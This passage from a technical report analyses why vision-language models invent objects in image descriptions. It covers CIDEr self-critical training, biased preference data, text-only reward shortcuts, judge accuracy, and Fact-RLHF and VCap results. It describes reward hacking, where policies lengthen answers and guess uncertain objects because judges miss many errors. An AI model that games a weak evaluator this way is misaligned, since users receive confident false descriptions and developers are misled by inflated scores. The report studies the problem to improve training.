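A simplified example shows how weak this deterrent is. In it, only single words count, and all have equal weight. The human caption has five content words, and the system's caption contains three of them and nothing else, so the similarity is $3/\sqrt{3 \times 5} = 0.77$. A fourth word raises it to 0.89 if it matches and lowers it to 0.67 if it doesn't. Adding the word therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of matching is above 46%, even if it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

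The training method, which Rennie and colleagues proposed in 2017, goes by the name of self-critical training. The system first learns to imitate human captions. Then, for each training image $v$, it writes a default caption $\hat{y}$ by taking the most probable word at every step, and a second caption $y$ by sampling words at random according to their probabilities. The update follows this gradient:

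$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(\mathrm{CIDEr}(y) - \mathrm{CIDEr}(\hat{y})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid v)$$

Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the default caption and less probable if it scores lower. The caption with the bench and the true caption came from two different systems. But if one system had written the true caption by default and sampled the false one, training would have made every word of the false caption more probable, including "bench", because it scored 0.33 higher in CIDEr.

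Rohrbach and colleagues found more cases by blocking TopDown from naming any absent object and comparing its captions with and without the block. For a photograph of a bed, TopDown's original caption described a cat sitting on the bed and scored 69.7. The blocked caption described the blanket and pillow instead and scored 52.5. For another photograph, the original caption wrongly called an animal a cat but correctly mentioned a frisbee, and it scored 37.0. The blocked caption left out both and scored 17.4, so the correct detail had added more to the score than the false object had taken away.

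CIDEr training did not have the same effect on every system:

| System | CIDEr, before and after | Captions with a false object, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown with an object detector | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

FC, a simple system that receives one summary of the image before it starts writing, improved slightly. With 5,000 test images, a one-point change could be chance, but TopDown's 5.2-point change could not. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalize false objects enough. Across individual captions, the correlation between a high CIDEr score and having no false objects was 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown. The systems fared in the same order under training, with FC doing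 best and TopDown worst. We would expect this from Laidlaw and colleagues' result that a proxy with a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty on change, but three systems are too few to establish it.

The false objects follow language habits that Rohrbach and colleagues found across captioning systems. Nearly all the systems hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object, often after the word "sitting". False objects also tended to come late in the caption, on average as the sixth word of nine, when the preceding words already suggest a continuation. These habits make a guess more likely to match what people wrote, and CIDEr rewards such matches. But the comparison with a language-only model used variants of TopDown with parts removed, not systems before and after CIDEr training, so it does not show that the reward made the systems rely on language more.

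The way a system picks its final caption also affects how often it hallucinates. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps several partial captions as it works and returns the most probable caption it finds. After CIDEr training, Att2In put a false object in 12.2% of captions with beam search and 10.8% without it. The rate without beam search is no worse than the rate before CIDEr training, so for Att2In the increase depended on beam search.

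Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, repeated the comparison without beam search. For UpDown, which adds an object detector to TopDown's design, the share of captions with a false object rose from 10.1% to 11.9% after CIDEr training. For AoA, a newer system, it rose from 9.1% to 9.6%, which could be chance, and the share of object mentions that were false barely changed (6.2% to 6.1%). These results support a real effect, but a smaller one than in TopDown.

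Biten and colleagues also gave both systems a list of the objects in the image, using true labels in training and an object detector's output in testing. With this list, UpDown's hallucination rate before CIDEr training dropped to 6.4%, and CIDEr training lowered it further, to 5.9%. AoA's rate still rose with CIDEr training, from 7.1% to 7.8%. The same imperfect reward increased hallucination in UpDown only when the model lacked the list, so their general claim that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more is too broad even for their own results.

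Another kind of reward reduced hallucination instead. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a system trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its captions from human ones. The share of captions with a false object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, although CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3. People rarely describe things that aren't there, so a false object may help the second network recognise a machine's caption.

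Human ratings are closer to what developers want than CIDEr scores are. Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate captions from five systems for 500 images. Adding a penalty for false objects to CIDEr raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. A reward model fitted to people's choices ought to learn that dislike of false objects without an added penalty.

### What a ranking teaches a reward model

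Long answers make this harder. If one description of a kitchen names nine real objects and an invented toaster, and another names four real objects and nothing false, an annotator could reasonably prefer the first. The label applies to the whole answer, so the reward model is trained on a preferred answer that includes the toaster. Yu and colleagues report that annotators usually cannot agree on how to rank answers that each have their own strengths and flaws, and that existing preference data is poorly labeled as a result. Even a clear ranking doesn't show what the right answer is. If both descriptions misread the clock on the wall, the preferred one still gives the wrong time.

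*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for judges, built with paid expert annotators, three to each example. In pilot rounds, all three agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some had marked answers wrong over details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. New instructions to look for major errors raised the figure to 75%. Under the same instructions, annotators also counted major omissions, so a caption that said only "this is a photo of a person" would fail. This rule is sensible because a description with no detail is useless, but it means that good labels reward detail as well as truth.

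Yu and colleagues divide the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people truly prefer, such as not inventing a bench. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature such as certain words or greater length that correlates with the preferred answers in the data but isn't the reason people chose them. $Y_n$ is noise, the many ways of wording the same thing. Noise slows learning but averages out over enough pairs. Shallow bias doesn't, because it favours the same features in pair after pair, and Yu and colleagues warn that a model which learns it can get reward without behaving better.

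Length is the easiest bias to measure. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three sets of preference pairs. It was longer in 67.8% of pairs in the RLHF-V data, where people corrected a model's errors, and 59.8% in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V chose between answers, but 31.5% in POVID, where the rejected answers are correct ones with false details added. Length therefore predicts the label, but the direction depends on how the pairs were made. These figures don't measure how strongly annotators favour length, because none of the three sets consists of ordinary human rankings.

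A reward model that used only length would minimise its loss on the RLHF-V pairs by scoring the longer answer about 0.74 higher, since $\sigma(0.74) = 0.68$. Training a vision-language model against that reward would make its answers longer, giving them more room for false objects. The same procedure would favour short answers on the POVID pairs.

A reward model that starts as a copy of the SFT model also inherits the limits of its image encoder. If the encoder produces the same vectors for a photograph with a small dog in the background and for one without, the reward model must give "a small dog lies in the background" the same score for both, even if the annotators saw the difference. At best, it can score the sentence by how often such sentences were right in the training pairs, and the SFT model relies on the same kind of frequency when it generates text. Wang, Tian and colleagues similarly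 point out that the blind spots of AI judges pass into the reward.

The overlap isn't complete. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which a model that had invented objects in a long description correctly said they were absent when asked directly. A reward model built from that model could catch such errors, because it has the necessary information and the errors come only from the model's writing habits. It could not detect a dog that its encoder had missed. Sun and colleagues tried to get around this limit by giving their reward model written facts about the image.

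### When a guess pays

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. A model is deciding whether to mention an object in a description. A mention earns $a$ for added detail. If the object is absent, the judge notices with probability $q$, and a noticed error costs $c$. If $p$ is the model's probability that the object is present, the expected reward for the mention is

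$$a - (1-p)\,q\,c$$

which is positive when

$$p > 1 - \frac{a}{qc}$$

Let $a = 1$ and $c = 4$. If the judge detects every false object ($q = 1$), mentioning an object raises the expected reward only when the model is more than 75% sure that the object is present. If the judge detects 40% of false objects ($q = 0.4$), the threshold falls to 37.5%. If $q$ is below 0.25, mentioning an object raises the expected reward even when the model is certain that it is absent.

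For an object with $p = 0.5$, the judge that detects 40% of errors gives the mention an average reward of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 4 = 0.2$. The mention's true value, with every error counted, is $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$. Under the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with $\beta = 0.1$, an average reward of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the mention by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. The model doesn't need to plan or deceive for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever scored well, and guesses at this level of confidence scored well on average.

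The threshold also helps in interpreting results, because a model can hallucinate less in two different ways. Suppose a model might mention 100 objects across a set of photographs. It gives 40 of them a 0.95 probability of being present, 20 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.1. These probabilities are accurate, so 38, 12 and 4 objects in the respective groups are present.

| Situation | Objects named | False | False share of mentions | Coverage |
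|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.375 | 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 92.6% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 70.4% |
| Threshold 0.375, doubtful objects now seen clearly | 52 | 2 | 3.8% | 92.6% |

In the middle row, a stricter reward has made the model drop all 20 doubtful objects, 12 of which were real. In the last row, the reward is as lax as before, but the model can now tell which of the 20 are present, so it hallucinates less without naming fewer real objects. The two rows have similar hallucination rates and differ only in coverage. Better perception also makes a poor reward less harmful, since few objects are left in the doubtful range where the reward encourages guessing. That may be why CIDEr training stopped harming UpDown once the system had a list of objects, though AoA did not benefit in the same way.

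Newer models seem to make most of their mistakes on absent objects that would fit the scene. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked five open models about objects in COCO photographs. The models recognised 92.5% to 98.6% of the present objects and correctly denied 85.6% to 97.9% of unrelated absent ones, such as a statue at a baseball game. They correctly denied only 54.6% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) to 86.8% (Qwen2-VL-7B) of absent objects that would fit the scene, such as a baseball cap.

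Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' vision is good enough and that language habits cause most of the errors. The first two results don't fully establish this. Ruling out a statue takes much less visual detail than checking whether a batter is wearing a cap or a helmet, and a model with a blurred view of his head would do well to guess. In addition, software and another vision-language model checked the labels, so some objects labeled "absent" may be in the picture.

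The hardest questions assumed that the absent object was present, for example by asking what logo appears on the batter's cap. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption 6.3% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the five models, rejected it 64.8% of the time. In the illustration, such a question raises $a$, because naming a logo looks like a helpful answer and saying that there is no cap can look like a failure to answer.

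### Reward models that barely need the image

If a reward model does not check objects against the image, removing the image should have little effect on its accuracy. Li, Wen and colleagues tested this with reward models built from InternVL2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate reward model on each of the three sets of pairs and measured how often it scored the preferred answer higher on unseen pairs from the same set.

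| Condition | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Image removed for testing only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No image in training or testing | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that had never received an image was on average only 1.2 points less accurate than one that had. Answer length explains little of the text-only model's accuracy, which fell only slightly when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test pairs so that preferred answers were not longer on average than rejected ones. In the POVID pairs, one clue was that the added false details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model could reject them without seeing the photograph.

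The surprising result is in the RLHF-V column, where each preferred answer is the rejected one with its errors corrected. Yu and colleagues expected this design to exclude shallow bias, yet the text-only model identified the corrected version 85.5% of the time. It may have learned which objects the original model tended to invent, or how annotators phrase a correction, but neither would help it determine whether a particular photograph contains a fork.

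A reward model that is accurate without the image may still use the image when it has one, since text and image might both indicate the right answer. Tests on other datasets give stronger evidence that reward models rely on text. When reward models trained on one set judged pairs from the other two, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID, which was perfect on POVID pairs, scored 47.8% in one of these tests, slightly below chance. Li, Wen and colleagues then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only reward model got them right. The normal reward models, which had the image, were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right, and they usually got the other pairs wrong.

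A reward that depends only on text cannot penalize mentioning an object only when the object is missing from the image. It gives "fork" the same score for every dinner image, so training teaches the model either to always use the word or to always avoid it. Avoiding it would lower the hallucination rate but also leave real forks out of descriptions. DPO learns from the same preference pairs and can pick up the same text cues.

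The partial remedy that Li, Wen and colleagues propose is to train a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and give each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model does badly on a pair (a loss of 1.2) and the normal one does well (0.4), the weight is 0.75. If text alone nearly settles the matter (0.1 against 0.3), it is 0.25. Training thus concentrates on pairs that need the image. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar ones.

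Even a reward model that relies on text can be somewhat useful. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. On a version of MMHal-Bench in which the GPT-4o judge could see the image, ordinary reward models raised the score from 3.26 to between 3.43 and 3.70. But they can lower scores on other tests. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability, selection by the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

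### How often judges miss the error

Developers also use general vision-language models to judge which of two answers is better. On the 5,211 pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench*, the best judges of late 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time. Accuracy reached 87.2% for short answers to visual questions, but only 63.5% for pairs of long answers where one was correct and the other was not.

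On long answers, all eight judges were also better at predicting which answer people preferred than at telling a correct answer from an incorrect one, a pattern Yasunaga and colleagues do not discuss. The preference was tested on separate pairs in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect. GPT-4o, for example, scored 69.0% on preference and 62.6% on correctness. With roughly 640 pairs in each group, some of these gaps could be chance, but all eight are in the same direction. A model trained on such verdicts would receive a clearer signal about what people like in an answer than about whether it is true.

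These accuracies give a very rough estimate of $q$. If a judge either notices the error or guesses at random, its accuracy is $q + (1-q)/2$, which makes $q$ about 0.74 for short answers and 0.27 for long ones. With $a = 1$ and $c = 4$, the thresholds for a mention would be 0.66 and 0.07, respectively. The true values could be quite different, because the errors include faulty reasoning and major omissions as well as false objects, and the human labels are uncertain. But the direction fits the account, since models invent the most objects in long descriptions, which judges also check least reliably.

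Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, tested judges more directly on hallucination, using 749 pairs of answers in which one answer describes the image wrongly. Of the errors they classified across the whole test, 59% were about whether an object exists. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer in 72.5% of the hallucination pairs and GPT-4o in 67.6%, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only 34.5% and Qwen2-VL-72B in 32.8%.

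These scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy, because Li, Wei and colleagues kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time. The selection also undermines the study's conclusion that judges are worse at perception than at reasoning, since the reasoning pairs were not filtered in the same way.

The selection does show how far different judges share their mistakes. If the pairs were merely difficult, a larger model that couldn't see the answer would guess and be right about half the time. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL-72B scored near 33%, so they chose the false answer in most cases, as the small models had. Voting over repeated answers didn't help much either. Asking five times instead of once lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's overall score by 1.7 points, while seven votes raised GPT-4o's by 2.4. Voting removes random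 mistakes, so a judge that gains nothing from it is probably making systematic ones. Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, specifically for judging worked better, raising its score by 14.7 points.

Judges have improved since 2024, but the newer figures concern other tasks. Kumar and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score 70% to 76% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and that their own small judge, MJ1, scores 77.0%. Before they added a reward for consistency, MJ1 picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, a bias unrelated to content. MJ1 has to describe the images before it compares the answers' claims with them.

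Kumar and colleagues also found some evidence against text shortcuts. When they gave the untrained version of their judge wrong or blank images, its accuracy fell close to chance. But half of that test asked which of two edited images was better, which no judge could answer without seeing them. On the other half, which tested reasoning, the judge had been right only 55.1% of the time with the correct images, so its accuracy could fall only slightly before reaching chance. Three of the four parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2 involve generating or editing images and the fourth tests reasoning, so a score of 77% on it doesn't show how often a judge would notice an invented toaster in a long description of a kitchen.

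## Does giving the reward model facts about the image help?

A reward model that misses false objects might catch more of them if it could check answers against a trustworthy description of the image. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2023 with LLaVA-RLHF. It scored higher than the model it started from but hallucinated in just as many answers, and their experiments do not isolate the effect of the facts. Better evidence comes from a 2026 captioning experiment, in which a reward based on the image and a reference caption improved accuracy much more than a reward based on the image alone.

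### Training LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues started with LLaVA-SFT+, a version of LLaVA with better instruction data. They added 122,000 examples based on human annotations (yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions) to 98,000 of the original LLaVA conversations. They kept another 60,000 LLaVA conversations for the stages after SFT.

For 10,000 of these, LLaVA-SFT+ wrote alternative final answers, and crowdworkers chose the better of two. The instructions told them to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to choose the more helpful one only if the two tied. Under this rule, the kitchen description with the invented toaster loses to the shorter, accurate one. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

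Labels can be wrong even when the rule is clear. One worked example for the crowdworkers shows a cat with its paws in front of its chest. According to the explanation, the first answer wrongly puts the paws under the chest and the second is accurate, but the printed label marks the first as having fewer hallucinations. This may be a misprint. The reward model also received both kinds of decision mixed together, with no label showing whether the crowdworkers had decided each pair on honesty or helpfulness. Sun and colleagues considered building a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later work.

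The reward model started as a copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-SFT+. It processed images at 336 × 336 pixels, while the 7-billion-parameter policy used 256 × 256, so it could in principle detect details that the smaller policy missed. It had no such advantage over the 13-billion-parameter policy, which used the same encoder at the same resolution.

Sun and colleagues then trained each policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a separate network, the value model, predicts that score from the text so far. PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The prompts were 50,000 questions from the LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and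 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Sun and colleagues trained for four passes over these prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

Early runs showed reward hacking. The reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's new answers, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the SFT model it came from. Policies also learned to write longer answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations. The usual remedy is to collect new human comparisons as the policy changes, but this is expensive and might not make the reward model better at checking answers against images. Sun and colleagues used existing annotations instead.

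### Facts, correctness and length

Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF) puts written facts into the reward model's prompt, between the image and the question. For most images, these facts are the five human-written COCO captions. For multiple-choice questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, they are three rationales, which are human annotators' short explanations of the right answer. The reward model receives the facts both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores the policy's answers. The policy never receives them, so the finished model can describe a photograph that has no captions.

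If none of the five captions for the photograph of the woman on her phone mentions a bench, that is some evidence that there is no bench. The reward model can use this evidence even if its encoder doesn't clearly represent what she is sitting on.

Fact-RLHF also adds three simple rules to the reward. With $f$ for the facts and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, the total reward before the KL penalty is

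$$R = r_\phi(v, f, q, y) + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{896} - 8\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{incomplete}]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The correctness term applies only to questions with a known answer. The length coefficient $\lambda$ is −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning questions, where longer answers earn slightly more.

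An extra 100 tokens lower a detailed description's score by about 4.5 points and a general answer's by 1.1, but raise a reasoning answer's by 0.3. If the reward model's score enters the sum on its original scale, the model would have to assign about a 99% probability to the longer description being better to offset the 4.5 points, since $\sigma(4.5) = 0.99$.

### What the ablation leaves open

Sun and colleagues compared versions of the method on a 7-billion-parameter policy. The table includes scores on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability.

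| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE F1 | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | none | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| + plain RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| + plain RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| + Fact-RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy having learned to earn higher rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Fact-RLHF added only 0.7 points on LLaVA-Bench but 0.3 on MMHal-Bench. Better instruction data had already raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.5 before any preference training.

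The last step in the table gives the reward model the captions and rationales, but it also adds a correctness term, a length term and a penalty for incomplete answers to the reward. No run adds only the facts or only the new reward terms. If plain RLHF failed on MMHal-Bench because its answers were longer, a length penalty might have fixed much of the problem without the facts. Similarly, the recovery on MMBench from 48.9 to 51.4 could come from rewarding correct choices, because MMBench is a multiple-choice test.

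The earlier calculation of when guessing increases the expected reward shows why it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using scores alone. With a judge that detected 40% of false objects, the model gained by mentioning anything it was more than 37.5% sure of. That threshold rises to 69% if facts double the judge's detection rate, or if a length penalty halves the gain from a mention. Only the facts can make the reward treat a real fork differently from an invented one, since a length penalty reduces the reward equally for both.

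The 0.3-point gain may also be within the noise of the test. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 1.3 on MMHal-Bench in the ablation but 1.55 in the appendix. It appears to be the same model, since its POPE and LLaVA-Bench results are identical in both places.

### Higher scores without fewer hallucinated answers

The appendix also gives the share of answers that contain a hallucination, which the main results leave out. The last two columns below can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of yes answers on the adversarial version of POPE, because half of its questions are about objects labeled as present.

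| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | False yes rate, POPE | Recall, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 67% | 19.4% | 79.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% | 13.3% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 55% | 11.2% | 75.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% | 8.2% | 72.8% |

These differences amount to one more hallucinated answer out of 96 for the smaller model and two more for the larger. The score could still rise because GPT-4 scores hallucinated answers from 0 to 2, depending on how informative they are, and answers without hallucinations from 3 to 6. A model can therefore gain points by adding information to answers that are still partly false. At least on this test, the results contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs".

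The questions about absent objects come closest to measuring object hallucination. Their average score fell from 2.08 to 1.83 at 7 billion parameters and rose from 1.75 to 2.67 at 13 billion, but with only 12 such questions, neither change is reliable. Scores for describing a whole image rose at both sizes, from 1.17 to 1.75 at 7 billion and from 1.50 to 2.25 at 13 billion.

The results on POPE are more favourable. LLaVA-RLHF affirmed fewer absent objects than LLaVA-SFT+, but it also denied more objects that were present. At 7 billion parameters, the false yes rate fell by 6.1 points and recall by 5.1, while accuracy rose by half a point. A stricter threshold for saying yes would explain most of this change, with little improvement in telling present objects from absent ones. Training on 10,000 yes-or-no questions with a reward for the right answer could have produced the change without the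 captions.

One sample answer shows how adding detail can increase the risk of error. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-SFT+ replied that it was at the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Sun and colleagues present the second answer as more helpful, but the reference answer relies only on a slogan welcoming visitors to Houston, which doesn't show which of the city's two large airports it is. On LLaVA-Bench, the largest gains were on complex reasoning questions, where the smaller model's score rose from 95.0 to 109.5. The reward favors longer answers to those questions, and GPT-4 had to judge the answers without the image.

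### Results from other groups

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF with LLaVA-1.5, the improved version of LLaVA from late 2023. Lower scores are better on every measure except coverage.

| Model | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, response level | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.0% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
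| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 51.3% | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52.0% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 47.3% | 38.6% | 52.3% |

LLaVA-RLHF does slightly better on Object HalBench and clearly worse on AMBER. Of the two tests, only Object HalBench is limited to COCO's images and object list. The COCO captions given to the reward model may have helped mainly with the objects such captions tend to cover, though the results don't test this directly.

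The RLHF-V study found the same split when people judged the answers. Yu and colleagues found false objects in 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF 13B's Object HalBench descriptions, against 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5 13B. But on MHumanEval, where people look for every kind of error, 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained a hallucination, against 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Counting only hallucinated objects, the MHumanEval rates were 37.7% and 30.8%, respectively. To illustrate how confidently LLaVA-RLHF can describe objects that aren't there, Yu and colleagues asked it what a photograph of a dog watching television was about, and its answer added two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl.

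They also tested whether models hallucinate common objects more often in scenes where those objects usually occur. For ten objects typical of living rooms, LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate was 23.7% across all images and 34.5% in living rooms. For LLaVA-1.5, the rates were 25.2% and 41.8%. Across four kinds of scene, the average increase was 5.2 points for LLaVA-RLHF and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5, so the scene affected LLaVA-RLHF less but still raised its hallucination rate.

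Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-RLHF had the lowest trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V on RefoMB of any model in their main comparison, at 26.3%. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B had a win rate of 36.9%. LLaVA-RLHF did better than LLaVA-1.5 7B on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, with an F1 of 83.9 against 77.7. That is consistent with its extensive training on short questions, from both its instruction data and its correctness reward.

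None of these comparisons isolates the effect of Fact-RLHF, because LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, not LLaVA-1.5. Yu, Xu and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF as a modification of LLaVA-1.5 and conclude that feedback from its reward model did not effectively reduce hallucinations. To test that, they would have needed to evaluate LLaVA-SFT+ as well. The results still show that the finished model was no more truthful overall than a contemporary model without any preference training.

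The published figures are also not all independent. The 38.1% from the RLHF-V study reappears in *RLAIF-V* and in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026). The 2026 paper's table also gives 46.3% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the figure that Yu and colleagues obtained for the 13-billion-parameter version. Yu, Xu and colleagues report 47.3% for LLaVA-RLHF 13B, about nine points above the repeated 38.1%, perhaps because the programs extracted object names differently.

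### What captions leave out

People who caption a photograph mention the main things in it and skip most of the rest, so an object's absence from the caption is stronger evidence that it isn't in the image for some objects than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's mentions of an object are true and that captions never include an absent object. If captions include the object 90% of the time when it is present, as they might for a bus filling the frame, only 13% of the model's mentions that the captions don't support are true. If they include it only 20% of the time, as they might for a cup on a crowded shelf, 55% of the unsupported mentions are true, which is close to the 60% for all mentions.

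Most hallucinations in long descriptions involve background objects, such as a cup, that captions tend to leave out. A reward model that penalised every mention of an object missing from the captions would discourage mentions of real background objects as well as invented ones, so descriptions would cover less of the image. If it learned to ignore the captions for such objects, it would have to rely on its image encoder again. In Fact-RLHF, the reward model has to learn this balance from 10,000 comparisons.

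A judge that has only the caption has less information about the image. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025) uses language models to produce preference labels from captions for training a reward model. It reports that a short caption limits what these judges can reason about, so few of their labels are confident enough to keep.

Fact-RLHF also needs images that people have already annotated, which limits the images available for training. COCO has five captions for each image, but the photographs that users send to a chatbot have none. A model may behave differently on medical scans or screenshots if its training with the reward did not include them.

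### Later judges with a reference

Yu, Xu and colleagues give their judge the correct answer to the question instead of captions. They built the judge from Qwen2-VL-7B and trained it on 8,400 responses labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3, to estimate the probability that a response contains a hallucination. For each prompt, LLaVA-1.5 writes five responses, and the judge picks the ones least and most likely to contain a hallucination. These form a preference pair for DPO only if the judge classes the first as free of hallucinations and the second as hallucinated.

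Yu, Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with two rounds of DPO, the first with the correct answers as preferred responses and the second with these pairs. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 55.0% to 12.3% on Object HalBench and from 34.7% to 13.6% on AMBER, where coverage also fell from 51.6% to 48.6%. These reductions in false objects are much larger than any reported for LLaVA-RLHF. But Yu, Xu and colleagues didn't train a judge without the correct answer, so it's again unknown how much the answer helped. Their pairs also differ from those of Sun and colleagues in who labelled them and how the policy learned from them.

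*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on captioning, includes the missing comparison. Its judge is a vision-language model that receives the image, a reference caption and the policy's caption. The judge lists facts that the policy's caption omits and facts on which the two captions conflict, then checks each against the image. To deal with imperfect reference captions, it counts an omission only if the image supports the missing fact, and it doesn't penalise the policy for disagreeing with the reference where the image contradicts the reference. It scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10 each, and the reward combines these scores, with very little weight on text quality.

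The references come from an existing captioning model, so the method doesn't need human annotation. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then repeated the training with parts of the judge's input removed. In the results below, factuality and coverage come from the CapMAS benchmark, precision and recall come from DecapBench, and higher scores are better.

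| Judge's input besides the policy's caption | Factuality | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
| Image and reference caption | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
| Image only | 76.27 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |
| Reference caption only | 81.37 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |

Without the reference caption, factuality didn't improve. Precision rose, but recall fell below its starting value, as it would if the model had simply made fewer claims. With the caption, precision and recall both rose. This is the clearest evidence so far that reference facts improve a reward, and that the gain doesn't have to come from making fewer claims.

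In the last row, a judge that never received the image produced almost the same factuality as one that did. The reward seems to have worked mainly by measuring agreement with the reference caption. The visual check, which was meant to correct bad references, added little, perhaps because the references needed few corrections.

Lu and colleagues argue that even weak references lead to the right result. They model an image as $N$ facts, of which the reference contains $m$, and assume that the policy's false claims fall on the $N$ facts at random, no two on the same one. The judge catches a false claim only if it conflicts with a fact in the reference. The probability that $e$ false claims all escape is then

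$$P = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

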